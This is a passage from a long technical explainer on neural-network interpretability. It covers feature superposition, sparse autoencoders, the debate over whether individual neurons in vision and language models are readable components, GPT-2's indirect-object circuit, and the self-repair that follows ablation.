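If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some of its neurons must be polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons are consistent with feature superposition but don't prove it. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model superposition explains.

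### Computing with shared neurons

The pentagon network only stores features and reads them back. To test whether a network can also compute with shared neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained one to return the absolute value of each feature, with feature values from −1 to 1. Two neurons can do this for one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six neurons, the trained network used exactly this circuit for each feature. With 100 features and 40 neurons, separate circuits would cover only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network used individual neurons for several features at once.

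The team traced one way two features can share a neuron. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2), and the network multiplies the result by 1/2 for output 1 and by 2 for output 2. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, the neuron's value is 0.5. Output 2 correctly receives 1, but output 1 receives a false signal of 0.25. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the neuron's value is 2. Output 1 correctly receives 1, but output 2 receives a false signal of 4. A second neuron then pushes output 2 strongly downwards whenever x₁ is positive, and the final ReLU turns the negative total into zero.

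The first neuron takes part in both absolute-value circuits, and part of the second neuron's role is to correct errors the first one introduces. A diagram of either circuit alone would leave out part of what these neurons do. The team also proposed that real networks may be noisily simulating larger, sparser networks in which every feature has its own neuron.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, later studied how far neurons can be shared in a network that must compute AND for every pair of its inputs. The obvious design uses a separate neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), for each pair. In their design, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs and becomes active when at least two of them are on. A later layer finds the AND of a particular pair by averaging all the neurons that read both inputs. Other active inputs can trigger some of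 those neurons falsely, but the average stays close to the right answer if few inputs are on at once.

As the number of inputs grows, this design eventually needs far fewer neurons than there are pairs of inputs, but the advantage may appear only at enormous sizes. The bound grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. For a million inputs, that power is about 25 billion before any constant factors, compared with about 500 billion pairs.

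Sharing also has a limit. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that computing m′ features, for a broad class of tasks that includes pairwise ANDs, requires on the order of m′ log m′ parameters and at least √(m′ log m′) neurons. The parameters have to specify which inputs each output combines, and the proof counts the information this takes. The number of features a layer can compute therefore grows no faster than roughly the square of its width, although the number it can store grows exponentially. The limit applies to a design flexible enough to compute any task in the class, so a particular task may need less.

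### The dispute over trained networks

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not whether training finds them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to have an example where training did find them. Their network had 50 ReLU neurons and was trained to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. It achieved a lower error than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the other 50.

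In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (June 2025), Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to an unintended effect of the set-up. The network's residual connection passed through a random embedding, which slightly mixed the inputs with one another. The neurons could lower the error by correcting for this mixing, without computing more than 50 ReLUs. They found that the advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it. Shi and colleagues point out that these results come from single training runs and that the full mechanism is still unknown.

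A 2026 follow-up restored the original claim for a modified network. As Shi and colleagues recount, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the residual connection and changed how training penalised errors. With the usual squared error, the network still processed half the inputs and failed to process the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it processed all 100 about equally well. Each input used five to seven neurons, and ten to twelve inputs shared each neuron. When the researchers moved one input's pattern of activity onto another input's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second input's in every pair they tested.

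This is good evidence that training can produce shared computation, at least in a one-layer network with a suitable loss. But the learned circuits can differ from the theoretical ones. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a small network on the pairwise AND task and found dense circuits, whereas each neuron in the design by Hänni and colleagues is connected to only a small random subset of the inputs.

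### Connections that mean nothing

Overlapping directions also affect the weights. In the pentagon network, the effective weight from feature i to output j is the dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ, which gives 25 weights. The task is to copy each feature to its own output, which needs only the five weights of 1. The other 20, ten at 0.309 and ten at −0.809, exist only because five directions have to fit into two dimensions. Someone reading the weights as a wiring diagram would conclude that feature 1 strongly inhibits outputs 3 and 4, although the task contains no such relation.

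*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from Anthropic, calls these connections interference weights and gives two definitions, which do not always agree. The first is based on comparing the observed weights with those the network would have if its features didn't need to share dimensions. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it does not raise the loss.

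In a network that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, the team could identify interference by training a second copy from a different random start. The real weights were positive in both copies, while the interference weights were unrelated between copies. In a harder version, 128 features shared 16 dimensions and each output depended on several inputs. Real and interference weights overlapped in size, so the team could not remove interference by discarding small weights alone.

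Testing every weight is impractical in a large model because ten million features have up to 100 trillion connections between them. Olah and colleagues suggest that interference weights may be the main obstacle to describing a whole model's circuits, rather than its computation on one example. They ask readers to treat the note as preliminary.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a follow-up to the note, reports the same problem in a trained one-layer transformer. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The researchers expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs, then deleted the 70% with the least effect on the model's predictions. The loss, a measure of prediction error, rose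 by only 0.01 nats. About 100 million connections still remained, more than 30 times the original model's parameter count.

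## Neurons as components: from the InceptionV1 car detector to language models

Every part on a circuit board obeys a law and usually has a job that its designer chose. A neuron also obeys a law, but nobody chose its job, so researchers have to find out whether it has one. If most neurons have a single job, a trained network is already divided into components, and researchers can study those directly instead of searching for overlapping directions like the ones in the pentagon network. Much of the field gave up on this idea in the early 2020s, but several groups took it up again in 2026, including one with a researcher who had helped to discredit it.

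### Curve detectors and dog heads

In their 2020 work on InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues were mostly optimistic about neurons as components. They offered seven kinds of evidence that the curve detectors in layer 3b really detect curves. Four concern what activates the neurons. Feature visualisation, in which an algorithm adjusts an image until it activates a neuron as strongly as possible, produced images of curves. The photographs that activated the neurons most also showed curves. Drawings of curves activated the neurons at the expected orientations, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When the team gradually rotated a photograph, one detector's activation faded as that of the next detector in the family rose.

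The other three come from the wiring. The weights leading into each detector amount to a method for finding curves. The later neurons that use its output detect shapes made of curves, such as circles and spirals. The hand-set weights described earlier reproduced much of the detectors' behaviour. An engineer would check much the same things about an unlabelled component: what drives it, what it drives, and whether a substitute works. The team could not rule out that some other, rare stimulus also activates these neurons.

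Listing the things that activate a neuron doesn't establish how many functions it has. In a four-layer circuit for dog heads, some neurons detect heads facing left, others detect heads facing right, and each group inhibits the other. Later neurons take input from both groups and respond to heads facing either way. The two views are quite different as patterns of pixels, but people would still describe these later neurons as having one function, because they immediately recognize both views as a dog's head.

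### The neuron for cats and cars

The team could not find such a link for some neurons. Neuron 55 in layer 4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues classed it as polysemantic. They rejected the idea that it responds to a property shared by cats and cars because feature visualisation produced eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

They worry about such neurons because of how they connect. Suppose a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another neuron with five unrelated meanings. The connection's single weight links each meaning of the first neuron to each meaning of the second, which makes 25 relations that nobody can consider separately. If training made the weight large because windows are evidence for cars, the same weight might also link windows to cats. A researcher can't read the weight as a fact about windows and cars,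 or change it without changing the other 24 relations. Adding a third such neuron to the path gives 125 possible readings.

The essay's other well-known example begins with a neuron in layer 4c that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. In the next layer, the team found no neuron for cars alone. The car signal went to several neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs. Since the network had already formed a pure car neuron, Olah and colleagues inferred that it mixed the two signals because doing so was useful, not because cars and dogs were hard to tell apart. Mixing would save neurons, and a later layer could still recover each signal as long as cars and dogs seldom appeared together. They called this superposition, and two years later Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in their toy networks.

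### Sparse autoencoders

If neurons are mixtures of features, researchers need something else to treat as components. The 2020 essay suggested "unfolding" a network so that each polysemantic neuron became several pure features, and sparse autoencoders later became the most common way to attempt this. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding" and trained an autoencoder on a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model.

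A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the activations of the first. It takes a vector of activations x and computes

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₁) + b₂)

x′ = W₂ f + b₁

The list f has more entries than x, often several times as many. Training pushes x′ towards x while keeping most entries of f at zero. Each column of W₂ is a direction in the original activation space, and the matching entry of f gives the strength of that direction on the current input. Researchers treat these entries as features. If cars and dogs activate the same group of neurons in different proportions, the autoencoder can give each its own entry. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied the method to InceptionV1's early layers and split some of their polysemantic neurons into purer features.

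The drawback is that researchers then study the autoencoder's version of the network. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several problems with this. The reconstruction is imperfect, so every analysis includes an error term that nobody can interpret. Learned features may split into several narrower ones, or fail to activate on cases that a more specific feature has absorbed. For example, a feature for words beginning with "s" may stay at zero on "snake" because a snake feature covers it. These problems are worth accepting if neurons do mix concepts arbitrarily.

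### A second look at InceptionV1

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of the 2020 essay who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, no longer thinks they do. His October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread its main examples. The essay is informal and presents its thesis as a working hypothesis.

Cammarata now thinks that the neuron for cats and cars detects V shapes. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高允毅, 2026), an account of the essay for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, explains how he reached this view. Feature visualisation can exaggerate. Because InceptionV1's training photographs include many cats and dogs, an algorithm that maximises activation tends to add whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron depends on them. Cammarata's team adjusted the algorithm to stay close to the way real photographs activate the neuron,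 and also looked at what makes the neuron's input most negative. Pointed fox faces, jets of flame, car fronts and V-shaped sprays from fireboats raised the input, while round faces, balls and wheels lowered it.

This contradicts the 2020 essay, which used feature visualisation to rule out a shared property. The new explanation is plausible, and the team could test it with its earlier methods, since drawings of V shapes with no cat or car in them should activate the neuron. It also has to account for the cat legs. The negative examples are weaker evidence about the neuron's role, because a ReLU turns every negative input into zero, so the neuron sends later layers the same output for a ball as for a blank wall.

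A comment on the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had also raised the possibility that a network's concepts may not be ones that people already have. For example, someone who knew little thermodynamics might see only unrelated cases in a direction that tracks entropy.

The car and dog circuit matters more for the theory because it was the original example of superposition. Suppose that dogs set two neurons to (1, 1) and cars set them to (1, 0). A later neuron with weights of 1 and −1 would output 0 for dogs and 1 for cars, recovering the car signal. The superposition account requires later neurons that do something like this. Cammarata reports that no later neuron reads out the car combination. According to 高允毅, his team traced the signal and removed connections, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both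 sides. Cars and dogs both do this in many photographs. The signal then continues into separate circuits for classifying cars and dogs.

Cammarata adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that he knows of no other published example. If he is right, the field based a large research programme partly on one mistaken case, and it loses its best-known evidence that a large trained network stores one concept among neurons for another. This wouldn't refute feature superposition in general, which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated in networks whose features they had chosen themselves.

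### Clean neurons and retrained networks

The most quoted figure in Cammarata's essay, that 99 to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret, comes from a version of InceptionV1 with an improved architecture, trained on the same data at the same size. The original team had found almost no such neurons in the last layer of their network, and when Cammarata retrained the original architecture, its deep layers were still messy. The figure therefore shows that training can produce a vision network with readable neurons, and that readability depends partly on design. It doesn't show that the network from 2020 was readable. Cammarata makes the weaker claim that even that network's least legible neurons seemed to have grown from one concept into neighbouring ones.

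He also trained the improved version at sizes that differed by a factor of 300. At smaller sizes, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while at larger sizes different neurons covered different cars. Superposition would instead predict that a network with too few neurons starts combining unrelated things in the same neuron.

In a harsher test, described by 高允毅, Cammarata cut layer 3b, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so signals could not bypass the bottleneck. All ten neurons were interpretable, with broader functions. One detected curves and loops in general, replacing ten detectors for separate orientations.

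This is some evidence against the idea that features overlap in a crowded layer, but curves may be the wrong features for testing it. In the toy networks, features overlapped only when they were rarely active, and curves are common in photographs. A layer short of space might do best to merge common features and still overlap rare ones.

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role branches during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高允毅 gives a longer chain from a vision model, where a neuron that detected rapeseed flowers came to respond to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and, eventually, broccoli. Someone who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic.

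Researchers can test the explanation by watching neurons during training, since each new branch should start next to an existing one. After training, the explanation is too flexible, because a patient analyst can connect almost any two things in four or five steps. It is also not obvious that a neuron that responds to flowers, dogs and broccoli has one job in the sense that a resistor does. Even if each branch is reasonably related to the next, the neuron's connections are still hard to interpret if the branches affect later neurons in different ways.

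### Neurons in language models

Researchers were originally more pessimistic about interpreting neurons in language models than in vision models. Cammarata recounts that the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an automated project he started at OpenAI in 2023 could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

Many recent language models use a gated neuron, which takes two weighted sums of its input and multiplies them:

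a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the neuron's input vector, g and u are lists of weights, and SiLU is another smooth variant of ReLU. The first factor, called the gate, is close to zero unless g · x is positive. The second can have either sign, so a can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata calls these two extremes "poles" and counts their jobs separately.

In preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. These estimates depend on which activations auditors ignore as too weak and what they count as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool reported that this neuron had unrelated jobs too, but many of these turned out to be cases where the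 word "boat" was about to appear. The tool missed this because it looked only at earlier text.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. The first criticism was fair when the essay appeared, because an auditor who can decide what counts as one job can strongly influence a figure like 90%. Experiments that don't depend on how jobs are counted are better evidence for treating neurons as components of language models.

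### Two hundred neurons for choosing a verb

Arora and colleagues, at Stanford and the research group Transluce, asked whether a circuit made of neurons has to be larger than one made of autoencoder features. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 458,752 neurons. For example, the model should prefer "does" to "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". The team used four sentence patterns, with 300 sentence pairs to find each circuit and 40 others to test it.

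They gave each neuron a score for its influence on the choice of verb, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set all the others to their average values. They measured the result by how strongly the model preferred the right verb, m, which is the difference between the two verbs' logits:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m of the full model − m with nothing)

"With nothing" means that every candidate neuron is set to its average value. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing and 3.8 with only the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. A second measure, completeness, sets the circuit to its average values and leaves the rest of the model running, so a circuit that contains everything relevant scores close to 0.

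About 200 neurons, counted separately at each token position, gave nearly perfect scores on both measures, matching the autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues explain that earlier comparisons favoured autoencoders because they used the MLP layer's output, after its second matrix has mixed all the neurons together. Using each neuron's activation before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better scoring method, which treats the model as linear around each input, closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

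The first change helps because an MLP layer writes its output in the coordinates of the residual stream, which need not be individually meaningful. Individual neurons have a special status that those coordinates lack, because the activation function works on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations would change what the network computes.

The result shows that a small set of neurons can do this task, and it doesn't depend on interpreting the neurons. But the attention heads, which were not among the candidates, kept running alongside the 200 neurons, and agreement with a distant subject needs something to carry information between positions. Subject-verb agreement is also an unusually simple behaviour to test, with two possible answers and sentences built from templates.

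Arora and colleagues then studied what neurons do in a harder task, using the version of Llama trained for conversation. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The method found 257 influential neurons. The team picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant and checked what the model answered. Suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capital of a different state. Five of the six groups could change the top answer in a way that fitted their label. The exception was the group for the general idea of a state.

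One neuron from the "say a capital" group was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state on most of a set of 50 such questions. This is good evidence that the neuron is a component with a recognisable function. Other neurons fit this description less well. One of the three in the group that promotes "Austin" was automatically labelled "words ending in 'un'", which doesn't indicate that it takes part in answering a question about Texas.

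### What a neuron adds to the output

Researchers usually describe neurons by what activates them. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap at Anthropic looked instead at what neurons do once they are active. A neuron adds its activation multiplied by a fixed vector, w, to the residual stream, so it can only add or subtract some amount of w.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the same Llama model that promotes the word "John" both in questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. Its automatic description covers only what activates it and doesn't mention John.

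Many electronic components are like this. An OR gate that sounds an alarm when either a door or a window opens has one job, even though it has two unrelated triggers. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. That helps with the problem of the 25 connections on the output side, because a later component that reads "John" from this neuron gets the same signal whether the context is passwords or Gospels. It helps less on the input side, where the weights still have to respond to both.

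Neurons can also be useful without further training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

### How many neurons a token needs

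In November 2026, Goodfire published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons in a layer into groups called experts and uses a router to choose a few experts for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its most extreme activations, roughly the top 3% and bottom 3%.

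They then grouped each neuron's strong activations into "modes" according to which earlier components caused them and which later components used them. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. The team acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

This approach answers the complaint that whether a neuron has "one job" depends on who is judging, because a good description should let someone predict the neuron's behavior. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write descriptions and gave them to another model. From a description alone, it could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This was the easiest test, since random text rarely fits any particular description. In a harder one, the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong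 activations with values that the model had guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. A model could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

So the descriptions are informative about strong activations. How useful they are to a person depends partly on how many neurons are needed at once. A later study, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number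 rose with size in all four families of dense models, which have no experts or router.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

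The same study found that Goodfire's figure is less extreme when it covers the whole model. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left alone another expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

inneratom-ai also suspects that routers flatter the neurons behind them. Neurons in experts seem to respond to very few kinds of token, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router made neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent tidiness there came from sorting the tokens first. The researchers had not yet tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token itself, and they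 had not yet tested Cammarata's figure of 90%.

The neurons could still have clear jobs, just as a processor is made of transistors whether a thousand or a million are active. But a larger number makes it harder to follow a computation from part to part. There are about 98 million pairs among 14,000 active neurons and about 41 billion among 286,000, so 20 times as many neurons means roughly 400 times as many possible interactions. Most of those are presumably negligible, but researchers would have to find out which. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, made a related complaint about Cammarata's essay. He wrote that it gives the public an unrealistic picture and that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. A complete list of labelled neurons would not by itself raise that figure very much,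 because it wouldn't explain how the neurons work together.

### Readable but not separable

A neuron is readable if a short description covers when it is active and what it adds. It is separable if you can work out what it contributes to the model's answer without knowing what the other neurons are doing. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about readability.

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, although the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. Suppose that five neurons each add 1 to the logit for "Austin", giving it a total of 5, and that "Houston" has a logit of 2.5. The model answers "Austin", and still does if any two of the five neurons are removed, but removing a third changes the answer to "Houston". All five neurons are interpretable, and their contributions to the logit add. But no single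 neuron can be identified as the one that stores the fact, and a researcher who removed each one alone would conclude that none of them did.

Gated neurons cause a different difficulty. Suppose "capital" opens a neuron's gate, with g · x = 2, and "Dallas" supplies the other factor, with u · x = 3. The neuron's activation is SiLU(2) × 3, or about 5.3. If either word is missing, the activation is zero. Each input has a clear meaning, but each is responsible for the whole activation, as with the cross terms in electrical power. Arora and colleagues' scoring method splits the credit equally between the two factors, so the shares add up to the activation, but the equal split is a convention.

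Even if every neuron had exactly one function, neurons would still have to pass information through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a well-trained model that is short of capacity to compress features into overlapping directions in the stream, where the need is greatest, but not in the neurons, where she thinks the interference would outweigh the benefit. This would reconcile most of the evidence, because the neurons would be readable while the weights between them would still contain many meaningless connections, like the one from "IN" to "utions".

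Arora and colleagues' results suggest how large the remaining task is. They could describe subject-verb agreement with about 200 neurons when they only identified which neurons mattered. To also trace which neurons influenced which, they started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness. They write that even these circuits contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers will need principled ways to group them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called Cammarata's work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability. Cammarata himself says it remains open how much combinations of neurons matter.

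## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2: removing a part

Removing a part shows how far its effects spread and whether they were predictable. The best-studied case in a language model is the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the indirect object, "Mary". A simple rule gives the right answer: list the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

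In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small predicts the name that is a sentence's indirect object. They generated 100,000 sentences from 15 templates. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the gap between the two logits, called the logit difference, averaged 3.56. They concluded that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads are responsible for most of this behavior. They did not try to explain the MLP layers.

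### Tracing the circuit backwards

Patching a head's output changes what every later part receives, so it doesn't show which route mattered. The team therefore developed path patching, which tests the connection from one head to one chosen receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and record every head's output.
2. Run the original sentence again, giving the sending head its output from the other version and holding all other heads at their original outputs. Record what the receiver would now take in.
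3. Run the original sentence a last time, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value, and measure the logit difference.

The first receiver was the final residual stream, which determines the logits. Three heads in the later layers strongly shifted the logits towards the right name through this route. They attended mostly to "Mary", and further tests showed that they copy almost any name they attend to, so the team called them name movers. The team then made the name movers' queries the receiver, found the heads that influence those queries, and continued backwards through the model.

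| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that record, at the second "John", to signal that the name is a repeat |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Signal the same thing by attending directly to the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
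| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) pass on two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where it first appeared. The team reversed or scrambled each signal and measured the logit difference in all six combinations. Adding a fixed amount for each signal, 2.31 for position and 0.99 for the name, predicted the results with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference. The effects of the two signals therefore nearly add, even though they act through the name movers' softmax.

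### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues ran three tests of the circuit. To measure its faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's performance.

To test whether the circuit was complete, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether both responded alike. Both did when the researchers removed random sets of heads or a whole group. But a search for the sets that caused the most disagreement found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the normal logit difference, so the circuit was missing something.

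"Interpretability in the Wild" tested minimality by checking that every head in the circuit mattered once some of the others were removed. Removing each one then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its normal value, though some heads contributed very little.

A simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. It was more faithful than the circuit of 26 heads. However, the completeness test showed that the simpler circuit could not do the task without its name movers, while the full model could.

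### The backup heads

The team discovered the backups when it removed all three name movers to check whether it had missed any similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Using path patching on the damaged model, the team found that other heads were now writing the right name to the output. It labelled eight of them backup name movers. Four had behaved much like name movers before the removal. The negative name movers also pushed less against the right name, and one began pushing towards it.

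*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response does preserve part of the behaviour. The paper calls these heads dormant, but together they already contributed 0.57 in the intact model.

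Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random units so that a network learns not to depend on any one of them.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. The study tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model at Google DeepMind on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

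Researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. Its direct effect is what it adds to the answer's logit through the residual stream, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though damage to one layer could disrupt others and make the total effect larger.

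In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. The team named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the layer's direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variation. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers lowering the logit less, rather than from another attention layer contributing more.

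In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) asked whether this also happens with single heads and ordinary text. They replaced individual heads' outputs with outputs from unrelated text, using a million tokens for some models. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the 0.3 difference as self-repair.

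Researchers found self-repair after removing many of the later heads, across several model families. It was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the removed head's original effect, so the model predicted the token better without the head.

### Repair by rescaling

Even some heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although no attention head or MLP came after them. The cause was the final layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shrinks the vector in the residual stream. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every remaining contribution. If r is the old divisor divided by the new one, removing a head's direct effect changes the logit by

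(r − 1) × original logit − r × direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the rescaling factor r is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Without rescaling, the change would be −0.5, so rescaling restores 0.19 even though no other part has taken over the head's function.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect, on average, on the tokens where the head matters most. Elsewhere they describe the figure as up to about 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. If a head's direct effect is 1 and the repair is 0.6, an offset of 0.3 is 30% of the effect but half of the repair. They treat the figure as a rough indication.

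Rescaling explains less in the indirect-object circuit. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation divisors fixed, the backups' importance still grew about 80% as much as when the divisors could change.

### Opposition that was already there

Self-repair can also happen because a later part stops counteracting the one removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, which causes a later neuron to subtract 0.7. Removing the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that small sets of neurons often behave like this, but the neurons differ from prompt to prompt. They doubted that self-repair has a single explanation.

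Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does, and that it is this kind of opposition. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually shifted these neurons from their normal values to the values they would have for the opposite answer, and measured how later parts of the model responded.

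The responses followed nearly straight lines, whereas a backup that switches on after a failure should stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later neurons and other directions, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, the responses of seven of the ten heads that the method could reach also followed straight lines, and all seven heads worked against the signal. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the responses checked in the true-or-false task. That doesn't contradict the earlier 30%, because reversing a neuron's signal doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, whereas deleting a head usually does.

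Opposition is also common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's outputs in five of seven model families. When they enlarged one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this pattern can't explain its backup heads.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that released opposition doesn't fully explain how other models compensate for removed heads either. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one from Pythia-410M, opposition from other heads fell almost to zero and backup heads contributed more. But cutting only the direct connections from those ten heads to the backups did not make the backups contribute more, so the backups seem to respond to changes that reach them by other routes.

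### Two resistors

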